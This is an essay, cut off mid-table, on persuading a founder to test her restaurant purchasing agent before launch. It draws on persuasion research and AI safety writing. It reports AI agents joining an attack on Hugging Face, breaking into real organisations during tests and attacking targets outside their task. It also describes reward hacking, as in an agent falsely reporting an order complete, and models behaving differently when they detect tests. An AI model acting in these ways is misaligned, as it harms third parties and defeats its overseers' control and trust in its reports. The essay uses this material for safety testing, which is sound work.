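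Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. Many were more interested in describing their existing research as AI safety than in changing it. A later note under the post, evidently Hobbhahn's, describes a period when he mostly talked to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. They were much more receptive, and were frightened just to hear that people are building something smarter than themselves without knowing how to control it. He guessed that fewer than one in ten had begun to spread the message or meaningfully changed their actions, which was still more than he had expected.

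These are one man's impressions, with no comparison group or count of results. AI improved and he became more senior during the same years that he changed his approach, so it's hard to know which made the conversations easier. He adds that he may have lowered his standards. But Gates's interviews support his impressions, since far fewer of those researchers did something new at work than reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. If the founder nods on Thursday, the adviser shouldn't assume she'll act.

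### Telling people what to do

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* gives the usual advice, which is to start with shared values, avoid jargon, listen first and not lecture. This is sensible for a conversation with a neighbour, but an engineer or founder might find some of the guide patronising, such as its observation that nobody would drive a car without brakes.

Its advice to skip jargon also seems to conflict with Hobbhahn's advice to speak the language of academics. The two are compatible if the adviser drops his own jargon and uses the listener's. He shouldn't say "alignment" to the founder, but he can say "credentials" and "access control" without explaining them.

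The advice against lecturing draws on what psychologists call reactance, the state of someone who feels that their freedom is under threat and wants to restore it. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, people may want to protect their freedom to hold a view, to change it, or to avoid committing to one. A founder who half agrees with an adviser could therefore still resist if pressed for an answer on the spot. She might disparage the adviser as well as reject the advice, a reaction that *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* also describes.

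Small differences in wording are supposed to matter here. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* notes in a review of health campaigns that people tend to find "you must" and "you have to" more threatening than "you could" or "consider". But it also criticises an earlier experiment for using language that no real campaign would use. That experiment's message told readers to "Stop the denial!" and said that a reasonable person would agree to donate their organs. People's dislike of such a message is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how they react to ordinary tactlessness.

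*When Visual Communication Backfires*, a set of experiments with persuasive images, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Each standard deviation increase in how threatened people felt went with an increase of 0.38 to 0.49 in reactance, and each standard deviation increase in reactance went with a drop of 0.21 to 0.52 in how effective they thought the message was. Multiplying these gives a drop in perceived effectiveness of 0.08 to 0.25 for each standard deviation of felt threat. That's modest, and it may overstate the causal effect, because people who disliked a message for some other reason could have reported more threat, more reactance and lower effectiveness.

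A large Dutch experiment tested talking down more directly. In *Receptive to an authoritative voice?* (2022), van Meurs, Oude Groeniger and colleagues showed 1,947 adults information about sugary drinks. Some saw only the facts, some also saw which official bodies the facts came from, and some saw the facts and official sources with patronising language, such as "Everyone should know this" and "It would be smart to". Most of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. The patronising version raised readers' sense that it threatened their freedom from 2.26 to 2.40 on a seven-point scale, but made no significant difference to their annoyance or their plans. Both versions with official sources made readers think slightly better of whoever wrote them.

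The effect differed by education, which matters for anyone advising engineers. Among people with higher education, the patronising version increased reactance by 0.22 points and made them 0.20 points more negative about cutting down on sugary drinks. It had almost no such effect on everyone else. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so the finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it. But it's plausible that people who think of themselves as well informed would mind being patronised more.

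Patronising language seems to do less harm than guides to conversation suggest, at least in a leaflet about lemonade. A patronising remark from a friend about the founder's own company could do much more harm.

The adviser can also tell the founder that the choice is hers. In an experiment Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual reported in 2000, 10 per cent of strangers in France gave money for bus fare after a plain request, and 47.5 per cent did when also told they were free to accept or refuse. However, in 2019 a journal retracted another of Guéguen's papers because of methodological weaknesses and statistical errors, so it would be rash to rely on the figure. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis found that the technique generally worked, but less well when people didn't have to decide immediately. It may therefore work less well on a founder considering a change to her release, who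 will probably want time to decide.

A better reason to say it is that it's true, because she controls the release. But the cards belong to her customers, and the adviser shouldn't let the sentence sound like a promise to keep quiet whatever she decides.

### Showing that you've understood

Another piece of advice is to use words that show you have taken in the other person's view. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to recognise such language in text. When government executives discussed policies they disagreed about, those whom the algorithm and their partners rated as more receptive also came across as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't show this link, so someone raising a risk can't judge their tone by how open-minded they feel, and would do better to try the opening out on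 a friend.

Francesca Gino is among the co-authors of that paper, which is a reason to give more weight to later experiments with new participants. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports several, along with an updated algorithm. Agreement and acknowledgement, as in "I see your point about", carry by far the largest weights, at about 0.26 each. Hedges such as "perhaps" add only 0.04, so a speaker who hedges every sentence but never shows that he has understood the other person gains very little. Negations such as "can't" subtract 0.07, and "just", "only" and "simply" subtract 0.05. Words like "because" subtract almost nothing, so the adviser can give his reasons freely.

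In one of these experiments, 729 Americans wrote replies to a political opponent. About half first received brief training in receptive language and a chance to win $50 for using it well. The training had a very large effect (a standardised difference of 1.44). A randomly chosen trained writer would sound more receptive than an untrained one about 85 per cent of the time. Another 2,328 people then answered the writers. Those who answered a trained writer thought better of the writer and were more receptive themselves. The difference in their receptiveness was smaller, at 0.31, which means that a randomly chosen person from this group would sound more receptive than someone answering an untrained writer only about 59 per cent of the time.

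The executives' conversations, which the later paper reanalysed, seem more encouraging. Across 119 pairs, the partners who started out less receptive became more receptive on average, while the average for the others hardly changed. The paper interprets this as a sign that the more receptive person has more influence. Some of the change may be regression to the mean, though, because people selected for a low first score tend to score higher the next time anyway.

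Yeomans and colleagues found that readers rated receptive messages as more persuasive, but these ratings don't show that anybody changed their mind. A preregistered field experiment tested whether good listening helps change minds. According to AlphaGalileo's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, nearly 1,500 Americans took part in ten-minute video conversations about immigration. Aharon (2025), in an article with the same title, reports that a compelling personal story shifted people's views durably whether or not the person telling it listened well. Attentive, non-judgemental listening made people less defensive and improved their opinion of the listener, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

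It still helps the adviser if the founder enjoys the first meeting, because he may need a second and she will be more likely to agree to one. But he also has to bring her something worth hearing.

### Asking before telling

Asking questions has similar benefits. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* describes an online experiment in which people who asked an opponent to elaborate made a better impression and received more receptive replies. The most developed version of this approach is motivational interviewing, which therapists first used with people who drank too much. The therapist mostly asks questions and reflects the answers back, so that clients state their own reasons for change.

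In 2010, Brad Lundahl and colleagues combined 119 studies of motivational interviewing. Motivational interviewing did better than weak alternatives, such as a waiting list or a leaflet, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it had no clear advantage over other specific treatments (a difference of 0.09). That is a respectable result for a short treatment, though the clients often already had some wish to change.

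Motivational interviewing did worse at changing political opinions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, predicted that it would beat the other methods they tried. They had GPT-4 try to persuade about 2,500 Americans on immigration or on politics in the classroom, and compared them with control groups it didn't try to persuade. A single generic message, a message tailored to the reader and a six-turn argument all worked about equally well, and the effects the researchers found were around 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Six turns of motivational interviewing often did the least, and had no significant effect on views about immigration.

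These were short chats with a machine, and a friend might do better. But the result makes sense, because the interviewing version of GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments. If the founder doesn't know that her agent can read the other cards, she has no doubts about it for the adviser to draw out. He has to ask what she already knows and then explain the rest.

Questions can also be condescending. A teacher who asks a class for the capital of France already knows the answer, and adults can usually tell when someone is quizzing them like this. If the adviser has seen the code and knows that the agent can read every card, he should tell the founder instead of asking her. On Thursday he doesn't know whether it can, so he can ask.

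He should send the question by email beforehand but save any disagreement for the meeting. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* (2026) found that pairs of people who strongly disagreed about subjects such as the college drinking age did so more constructively aloud than in writing.

### The first minute on Thursday

If the adviser were nervous and unprepared, he could easily open like this. Much of what he says is true, and he means well.

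| What he says | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "I know you're busy, so I'll keep this simple." | He wants to save her time, but she may hear that she couldn't follow the full version. |
| "Founders never think about what happens when things go wrong." | This criticises a group he doesn't belong to. It's also false of her, since she ran a three-month pilot and refunded the errors. |
| "You need to understand that an agent doesn't just follow instructions." | He gives her an order and then a lesson in her own trade. "Just" makes it worse. |
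| "I'm sure you've put in some basic safeguards." | He has graded her work before seeing it, as Kokotajlo did with "amateur". |
| "Have you even considered that it might use another restaurant's card?" | "Even" tells her which answer he expects. If she hasn't considered it, she has to admit this in front of her developer. |
| "This is how AI disasters start, so you can't launch in November." | He goes from a payment card to disaster without saying how, and makes his largest request before anyone has checked a fact. |

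The better version raises the same fear about the same card.

| What he says | Why he says it |
|---|---|
| "I'd like this launch to go well." | People judge a critic by his motives. He should say this only if he means it. |
| "I understand that each agent has instructions to spend only what its own customer has authorised, and I agree the pilot went well. Eleven wrong orders out of 9,000 is good." | He acknowledges her view and agrees with the part he believes. The figures show that he was listening. |
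| "I don't know how the agent gets at the cards, so I may have this wrong." | He hedges once, about something he doesn't know. |
| "If a card is declined, what would stop it from trying another restaurant's?" | It's a real question about the system, and the developer has had time to look up the answer. |
| "If it can't reach the others, I'll drop this." | He tells her what would change his mind, so she can see that the question isn't a trap. |
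| "If it can, your customers could lose more in a day than you have in the bank, and I'd like us to test it this week. The launch is your decision." | He is polite about her and plain about the danger. The request is small, and he leaves the large decision with the person who has to make it. |

He can say all of this in about a minute. No experiment has tested these lines, and there is little evidence for some of the choices. If he forgets the exact words, it matters most that he gets her position right and asks something he wants to know.

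The better version leaves out the word "extinction" and his larger fears about AI. Hobbhahn found it easier not to mention extinction unless somebody asked, and the purchasing agent is dangerous enough to raise on its own. If the founder asks him whether he's one of those people who think AI will kill everyone, he should answer honestly and briefly, and say that he would ask the same question about the cards either way.

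She may still take offence. If she says, "You must think we're idiots," insisting that he was polite won't help. He can say he must have put it badly, ask what she has already done about the cards, and let her developer answer.

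## Arguing about the system, not about how the builder thinks

Suppose the developer confirms on Thursday that the agent can read every restaurant's card. The founder says it doesn't matter, because the agent's instructions forbid it to use the cards. The adviser suspects she is rationalising because she wants to launch in November. He may be right, but if he tells her so, they will probably spend the rest of the half hour arguing about her honesty and learn nothing about the agent.

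### Looking for bias and finding none

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) had 91 Stanford students rate themselves against other students on six traits, including objectivity and selfishness. Seventy-nine rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and were asked how their ratings would compare with the most objective measure available. Only 24 per cent of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favourably, while 63 per cent thought their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent thought they were too modest.

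Some of the 79 were presumably right, since some students really are less selfish than average. A builder who denies that she's biased may be right too.

In another experiment, pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenters randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than the low scorer did. The students then read about self-serving bias and saw each other's scores and opinions. On a seven-point scale, students in those 15 pairs rated the score's influence on their partner's opinion at 4.30 and on their own at 3.57. The adviser should expect the same bias in himself. He'll find it easier to see how the November launch is affecting the founder's judgement than how years of worrying about AI have affected his own.

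Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes this partly to how people check for bias. They judge others by their actions but look inward for a biased motive when judging themselves. Since most biases work without our noticing, people can search honestly and find nothing. If the founder asks herself whether the launch date has swayed her, she'll probably think of several engineering reasons for her view and sincerely report that it hasn't.

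Warning people about a particular bias doesn't help much. In *I AM Being Fair*, Frantz (2006) told participants that liking someone biases people's view of a conflict and asked them to correct for it, but they failed to. Pronin reports that people stopped showing the blind spot after learning how little introspection reveals, although she left open whether they then corrected their judgements. Teaching the founder this would mean giving a psychology lesson in a meeting they agreed to have about payment cards.

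Pronin and colleagues found one useful exception. Students didn't think they were less prone than their classmates to procrastinate or underestimate how long their work would take. People discover these failings when the deadline passes. So even if the founder denies that she's biased, she may still happily tell the adviser what surprised her in the pilot, which is more useful to him than an admission of bias.

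### When people think an opponent is biased

Kennedy and Pronin's *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008) examined how suspicion of bias affects an argument. Princeton University's *Taking a deeper look at how people relate to each other* (2009) describes one of their experiments, in which students read a mock interview with a college president about affirmative action. The more the students disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. According to Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, it made no significant difference whether her position was moderate or extreme.

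Other participants chose how to deal with a senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Some read a profile that made the senator seem prone to bias, and others read one that made the senator seem objective. Nearly everyone preferred to cooperate, but they were more willing to attack the senator's credibility if they thought the senator was biased. Participants also thought an opponent who used aggressive tactics was more biased than one who cooperated, and were more inclined to respond aggressively. If both sides react this way, the argument gets worse with each exchange.

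These disputes were imagined, and nobody in them accused anyone else of bias, so they are better evidence of how suspecting bias affects the person who suspects it than of how people react to being accused. Once an adviser has decided that the founder is rationalising, he is likely to listen less carefully to her reasons, even if he never mentions his suspicion.

Telling the founder "You lack security mindset" has the same drawback, and she also can't do anything about it by November. If she asks whether he thinks she's fooling herself, he can tell her, but he'd do better not to bring it up first.

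### Teaching people to reason first

Yudkowsky tried a much more ambitious version of the meta-level argument. He wrote hundreds of blog posts on how to reason well, known as the Sequences, partly so that readers could judge his argument about AI. UnHerd describes how the project grew. He wanted to write a fairly unimportant post that used an analogy with an AI's utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how preferable they are. To explain that, he had to explain something else first, and over the next month he wrote about two dozen posts on evolution.

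The posts came to about a million words. The edited ebook is roughly 600,000 words, which takes about forty hours to read at 250 words a minute. Bensinger writes in *Rationality* that the posts date from 2006 to 2009 and the book from 2015. He describes the book as an introduction to ideas behind LessWrong, Yudkowsky's institute and much of the effective altruism movement.

Yudkowsky's essays influenced people who chose to read them, but a founder weeks from a launch is unlikely to read them. In the preface to the book, he regretted focusing on the theory of rationality when his readers needed practice. Some readers were also enthusiastic about his conclusions on AI but not very tactful in presenting them.

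In 2010 Ben Goertzel wrote a blog post about his own AI project, OpenCog. He was already familiar with the arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had helped fund OpenCog, and Goertzel had been its director of research, at least in title. Many commenters influenced by the institute said that building AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone. They hoped he would fail, and one compared going ahead to committing the Holocaust.

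Goertzel replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found the argument set out clearly, so he set it out himself, in four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them.
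3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself suddenly and enormously, which people call a hard takeoff.
4. A hard takeoff will probably end badly for humans unless it starts from a provably safe design.

He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He thought human values were fairly robust, that progress towards a hard takeoff would be gradual, and that proving a practical AGI safe was probably impossible. He also objected that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it's likely.

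Goertzel's objection is a good one, but it supports less than he wanted. He admitted that he couldn't estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with much confidence. Given that uncertainty, he could fairly reject a claim that disaster was highly likely, but he had little basis for treating it as negligible. Engineers don't normally ignore a possible failure of that size just because nobody has worked out the odds.

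He proposed instead to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and then decide whether to continue, pause or do something else. Rather than calling him a murderer, which gave him nothing to test, a critic who wanted to change his mind could have asked which results from an artificial toddler would make him pause.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, did better two years later. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with a list of things the two seemed to agree on, such as that humanity was on a risky course in general.

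Abstract warnings kept meeting the same difficulty. Somebody who can hardly get his program to work understandably doesn't fear that it might take over the world. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) was responding to a philosopher's article about machines that design ever more intelligent machines. He wasn't "remotely worried", and he mentioned the many months he had spent toiling over an AI algorithm.

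### The move to concrete problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) restated the concern in terms that other machine-learning researchers already used. They thought that discussions of extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal, could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. They wrote instead about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They listed five problems, illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and proposed experiments on each. The same problems apply quite well to the founder's agent.

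| Problem | The cleaning robot | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster | Signs a credit agreement to get a cheaper order |
| Reward hacking | Disables its own vision so that it finds no messes | Reports an order as complete because it scores well for completed orders |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask about every object before throwing it away | Runs for weeks, while the customer sees a statement once a month |
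| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Finds out whether a new supplier is honest by sending it £5,000 |
| Distributional shift | Uses habits from the office on a factory floor | Meets a declined card for the first time with nobody checking |

Amodei and colleagues also explained why the obvious remedies fall short. A designer who is worried about the vase can penalise the robot for breaking it, but the robot may then damage a wall or short out a socket. If the designer penalises every change to the room, the robot will try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. An engineer can join in this reasoning at any point, suggest a better penalty and find out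 what is wrong with it.

They would prefer the robot not to bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. Similarly, the adviser can object to giving the agent all six hundred sets of card details that the founder stores without claiming that the agent intends to use them.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still includes the list, alongside a later survey that widens safety to include monitoring and the setting in which people use a system. It's hard to say how much the new wording achieved, since AI was also improving quickly and more researchers would have taken an interest anyway. The new wording also had a drawback, because a researcher can spend a career on problems like the vase without asking what happens when the robot is cleverer than its owner.

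### Which readings researchers liked

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reported a small test of how researchers reacted to different introductions to AI safety. About 28 researchers, picked at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences, read or watched eight pieces and rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. They rated Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* highest and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI lowest. They often complained that the readings were philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears and lacked empirical evidence.

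The ranking is less exact than it looks. The researchers' average liking was 5.7 out of 7 for the top piece and 5.4 for the second, a talk by Gates, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone got the pieces in the same order and could see who wrote them, so fatigue or a famous name may have affected the scores. Nobody measured whether the pieces changed the researchers' view of the risk. One commenter pointed out that the best-liked pieces were less direct about extinction and might lead people to work on problems with little bearing on it.

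Another commenter thought the exercise was based on the assumption that the arguments were correct and only needed better framing. The criticism is fair, and an adviser who looks for the perfect article to send the founder may be making the same assumption.

Steinhardt's posts also discuss how to think about future AI. He compares engineers' habit of extrapolating from current systems with philosophers' use of thought experiments, which he argues machine-learning researchers undervalue. So researchers seem to tolerate discussion of how they reason when it comes from a colleague who compares two methods and doesn't tell them they're thinking badly.

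### Turning an edge case into a test

The adviser can do something similar with the declined card. At the moment it's a story, and the founder thinks it's a silly one. He could turn it into a test on her own system:

1. Describe the situation exactly. The agent has an urgent order, the restaurant's card fails, and the details of another restaurant's card are within reach.
2. Recreate it in a copy of the system with fake accounts, fake suppliers and no route to the real ones.
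3. Decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and what each of them will do if the agent fails or passes.
4. Run it many times with different orders, suppliers and error messages, and then let somebody try to make the agent fail.

Agreeing on a test and what its result would mean before running it prevents rationalising better than accusing someone of it, and it commits both the founder and the adviser. If the founder has already agreed that the test is fair, she can't dismiss a failure afterwards as unrealistic. The adviser has to say in advance which worry he'll drop if the agent passes.

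If they expect the agent to pass, they should also decide how many runs are enough. Suppose they try it 300 times and it never touches the other card. If the agent really failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

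highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of clean trials

At 10,000 runs a day, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 100 failures a day. To be confident that the average is no more than one a day, the testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

The founder's numbers are smaller. At the pilot's rate of ordering, six hundred customers would place about 1,500 orders a day. If one card in a hundred fails, the agents will meet about 15 declined cards a day. Even if the agent never uses the wrong card in 300 trials, that failure could still happen about once a week. If it uses the wrong card in 2 of the 300, she will have seen the failure herself and should expect it roughly every ten days.

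The agent never paid for anything unsupervised in the pilot, so the pilot contains no trials of the failure the adviser is worried about. The rule therefore can't be applied to the pilot's 9,000 orders to conclude that the agent goes wrong in this way at most once in 3,000. Even that rate would allow one failure every two days.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If all three hundred are versions of the same order from the same fish supplier, the founder learns little about how the agent handles butchers. Random trials are also nearly useless against somebody searching for the rare bad input, as Coral's calculation about one-kilobyte inputs shows, so the test needs a person who is trying to beat the agent. If a good engineer spends two days playing a dishonest supplier and fails, that is some evidence that the agent can resist an equally good engineer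 for two days, but a better or more patient one may still succeed.

### Imagining that it has already failed

The adviser will think of only some of the situations worth testing. The founder and her developer could think of more, if he can get them to try without implying that they've neglected to. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed a method for this, the pre-mortem, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. A team imagines that its project has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and then they take turns reading out their reasons.

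In the founder's case, the adviser might ask everyone in the room to suppose that it's next March and the agents have cost the company £300,000, and then to explain what happened. This is a question about the system, and the founder has to answer it too. People can look clever by finding a flaw, whereas pointing one out in an ordinary planning meeting might seem disloyal.

The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, and credited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But in their experiments, they counted and classified the reasons people gave without checking whether those reasons were correct. Treating the outcome as certain also seemed to matter more than placing it in the past.

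In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. They reported that a pre-mortem lowered participants' confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone ended up with a better plan. Still, a pre-mortem takes perhaps fifteen minutes and is worth trying just because it can produce a list of failures to test.

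### What a demonstration settles

In computer security, anyone who says a program has a particular flaw is expected to produce a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration of the flaw. This norm saves developers from chasing imaginary problems and dealing with critics who want to look clever. It would also suit the adviser, because if he and the developer can show the founder a log in which the agent pays for one restaurant's fish with another restaurant's card, he won't need to discuss her state of mind.

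The demonstration would show that the failure can happen, but not how often it will happen or how much it will cost. When the adviser says that the agent might use another card, the founder can reasonably ask him for a demonstration. But if she says that it never will, she is making a much stronger claim, and he can ask for her reasons without having a working attack.

Security people don't always wait for a proof of concept either. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, treats some crashes as security problems because they show signs of corrupted memory, and presumes that somebody could exploit at least a few of them with enough effort. It can presume this because attackers have exploited many similar bugs before. Cryptographers held a conference on protecting data from quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was a quantum computer factoring the number 15. They didn't need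 to wait for a large quantum computer because they had a mathematical proof of what one could do. AI safety has less of a track record and less mathematical proof to rely on, so its case depends more on demonstrations.

Demonstrations have changed the minds of some builders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He has said he was impressed by a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny, and by the idea that thousands of copies of a digital system can share what each one learns. Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years, but says he took them to heart only after ChatGPT appeared and he began to worry about the future of his children and grandson.

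Both men were persuaded mainly by how capable AI had become. LeCun could see the same systems and wasn't persuaded, so even three experts who shared a prize for related work can disagree about what that evidence shows. A demonstration of capability may also simply delight a founder, so the adviser should show her a failure instead.

An argument about the system can cite several incidents from 2026. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after agents probed American government websites.

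These cases show that AI agents can reach real systems without permission, which most people would have called science fiction in 2022. But the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases happened during tests, the Hugging Face one in an evaluation of hacking skill, and her agent buys vegetables. She can reasonably say that the comparison is loose, and the incidents don't replace a test of her own agent. They also show that a carelessly set up test can do harm, so it's important that the suppliers in the copy are actually fake.

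A simulated test by Britain's AI Security Institute is probably more useful to her, because it harmed no real organisation and produced a rate that people can argue about. *The Next Web* reported in September 2026 that the institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The figures don't describe the version the public uses. But the rate more than quadrupled from one model to the next, so if the founder tests her agent and then switches it to a newer model, she should run the test again.

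### Facts or technique

For an adviser choosing between showing a log and making a more skilful pitch, recent experiments on persuasion mostly favour the facts. In a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average after three rounds, and the effect was still there two months later. *Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up, varied the model's instructions. The conversations seemed to work without any effort to build rapport, but the effect largely disappeared when the model had to argue without facts and evidence.

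In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tried many more approaches with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, who talked to AI models about political issues. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Some well-regarded techniques, such as recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. The same team's *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) reported that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising money. An AI that can answer every objection with a statistic has an advantage over a canvasser, but it may have others, such as never getting tired.

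The subjects of these experiments were members of the public, and most couldn't easily check what the model told them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, and some of the "facts" that persuaded people were false. But the founder and her developer know the agent better than the adviser does, and would notice a false claim about it. One log from her own system would probably impress her more than thirty loosely relevant facts about AI, and she could stop listening if the adviser makes a single mistake about how her agent works.

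### When nobody can run the test

Some dangers can't be tested safely. A fully realistic test of whether a very capable AI will take control as soon as it can would mean letting it try. Models can also sometimes detect that they're being tested, so a clean result may show only how they behave in tests. And the failure that matters most may be one nobody has thought of, so nobody can set up a test for it.

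Arguing only about the system is difficult for the adviser because his best argument may be a meta-level one. "There are probably failures that none of us has imagined" is about the limits of what people in the room can imagine. It applies equally to every product ever made, and most of those are fine, so a builder can agree with it politely and do nothing.

Coral's treatment of the password file, where she wrote down the assumptions and removed the ones she could, suggests a way round this. The adviser can ask the founder to help him list the assumptions behind her own belief that the agent is safe. They might be:

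- The agent follows its instructions when a card fails.
- Nothing on a supplier's web page can change those instructions.
- A newer model will behave as this one does.
- If money goes missing, somebody will notice within a day.

These statements are about the system rather than the founder's thinking, so she can dispute the list, add to it, or point out that she has already tested one. Suppose she's 95 per cent sure of each, that they are independent, and that her customers' money is safe only if all four are true. Then she should be about 81 per cent sure that it's safe (0.95^4). She may not have realised that her own estimates left nearly a one-in-five chance of trouble, and the adviser can show her this without contradicting any of them.

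They can then look for assumptions the design could do without. Coral quotes a proverb that the only gear that never fails is the one designed out of the machine. If the agent could reach only its own customer's card, the safety of the other restaurants' cards would no longer depend on the first three assumptions. This would also prevent many failures nobody has thought of, because they would all require the agent to reach one of those other cards.

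Yudkowsky similarly argues that if an AGI searches for something that would hurt you, you shouldn't rely on it finding nothing. He would rather have people approve the methods an AI may use than try to list the ones it may not. The founder's agent is now free to look for any way of getting an order through, and her instructions rule out only the bad ways she has thought of. The adviser could ask what the agent would lose if it could pay only by methods the customer had approved.

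The founder may still hear this as an argument about probability, as the man who talked to Yudkowsky about self-improving AI did. She might say that a supplier will never tamper with a web page to steal a few crates of tomatoes. The adviser can ask how much work it would take to protect the system even if one did, without having to persuade her that one will. If her developer says two days, they only need to decide whether the protection is worth two days' work, which is much easier than agreeing on how likely the tampering is.

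## Choosing what to ask for first

If the developer can protect the cards in two days and the founder agrees, the adviser will leave Thursday's meeting with one safety measure, which would keep each agent away from other restaurants' money. But an agent could still sign a credit agreement, or pay a dishonest supplier with its own customer's card. The adviser would prefer that the founder launch with fifty customers instead of six hundred. He could ask for that on Thursday and risk losing the two days of work on the cards, or he could secure that work first and ask for the smaller launch later.

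Amber, who asked Coral to start with the cheaper interventions, would take the two days.

### The case for starting cheap

A small request is easier to grant, and it does less damage if the adviser is wrong about the system. A founder who spends two days preventing something that could never have happened loses only those two days, but if she delays her launch by three months for it, she may lose customers she can't win back, and she will probably stop taking the adviser's calls.

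Easy measures can also produce evidence early. To separate the card data, the developer has to find every part of the program that reads it, and he may discover that a forgotten refund script can read all of it too. That discovery would help the adviser's next request more than another argument would. The adviser and the founder will also have worked together on something that went well, which is useful if he later needs to ask for something she won't like.

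Yudkowsky's character Coral thinks people fool themselves this way. When Amber proposes phrasing the advice so that Topaz will want to hear it, Coral agrees that Amber could find such a message. It would sound related to drone security and require little from Topaz, but the drones would still be insecure. Topaz would become agreeable, Amber would feel she had a powerful ally, and she would be happy until the drones went on sale.

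Coral's underlying reason is that nobody can add security to a finished design. Amber imagines spending a couple of days putting a password on every service that faces the Internet. Coral answers that everything an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does everything those parts interact with. She says OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, can't do a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu system does, because they can't review that much code with the same care. For a project as new as the drones, she expects security to lengthen development by 50 per cent or two years, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound.

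Her objection is strongest when somebody is looking for a way in. If the drones have ten holes and Topaz closes the three cheapest, a thief will use one of the other seven. But nobody chooses which hole causes an accident, so if all ten cause equal numbers of accidents, closing three prevents 30 per cent of them. Before the adviser asks for a partial measure, he should know whether he is worried about accidents or about somebody looking for a way in.

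### What a day of engineering buys

In another invented case, a company much larger than the founder's sells a purchasing agent to big businesses. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent will lose the company $50 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. The company can take three measures:

- Caps on what the agent may do and spend would take 3 engineer-days and remove 30 per cent of the expected loss.
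- A test by outside specialists would take 10 engineer-days and remove 40 per cent of what remained.
- A staged release, in which the company adds customers a few at a time and watches for trouble, would take 60 engineer-days and halve the rest.

| Measure | Engineer-days | Expected yearly loss before | Saved per year | Saved per engineer-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps | 3 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
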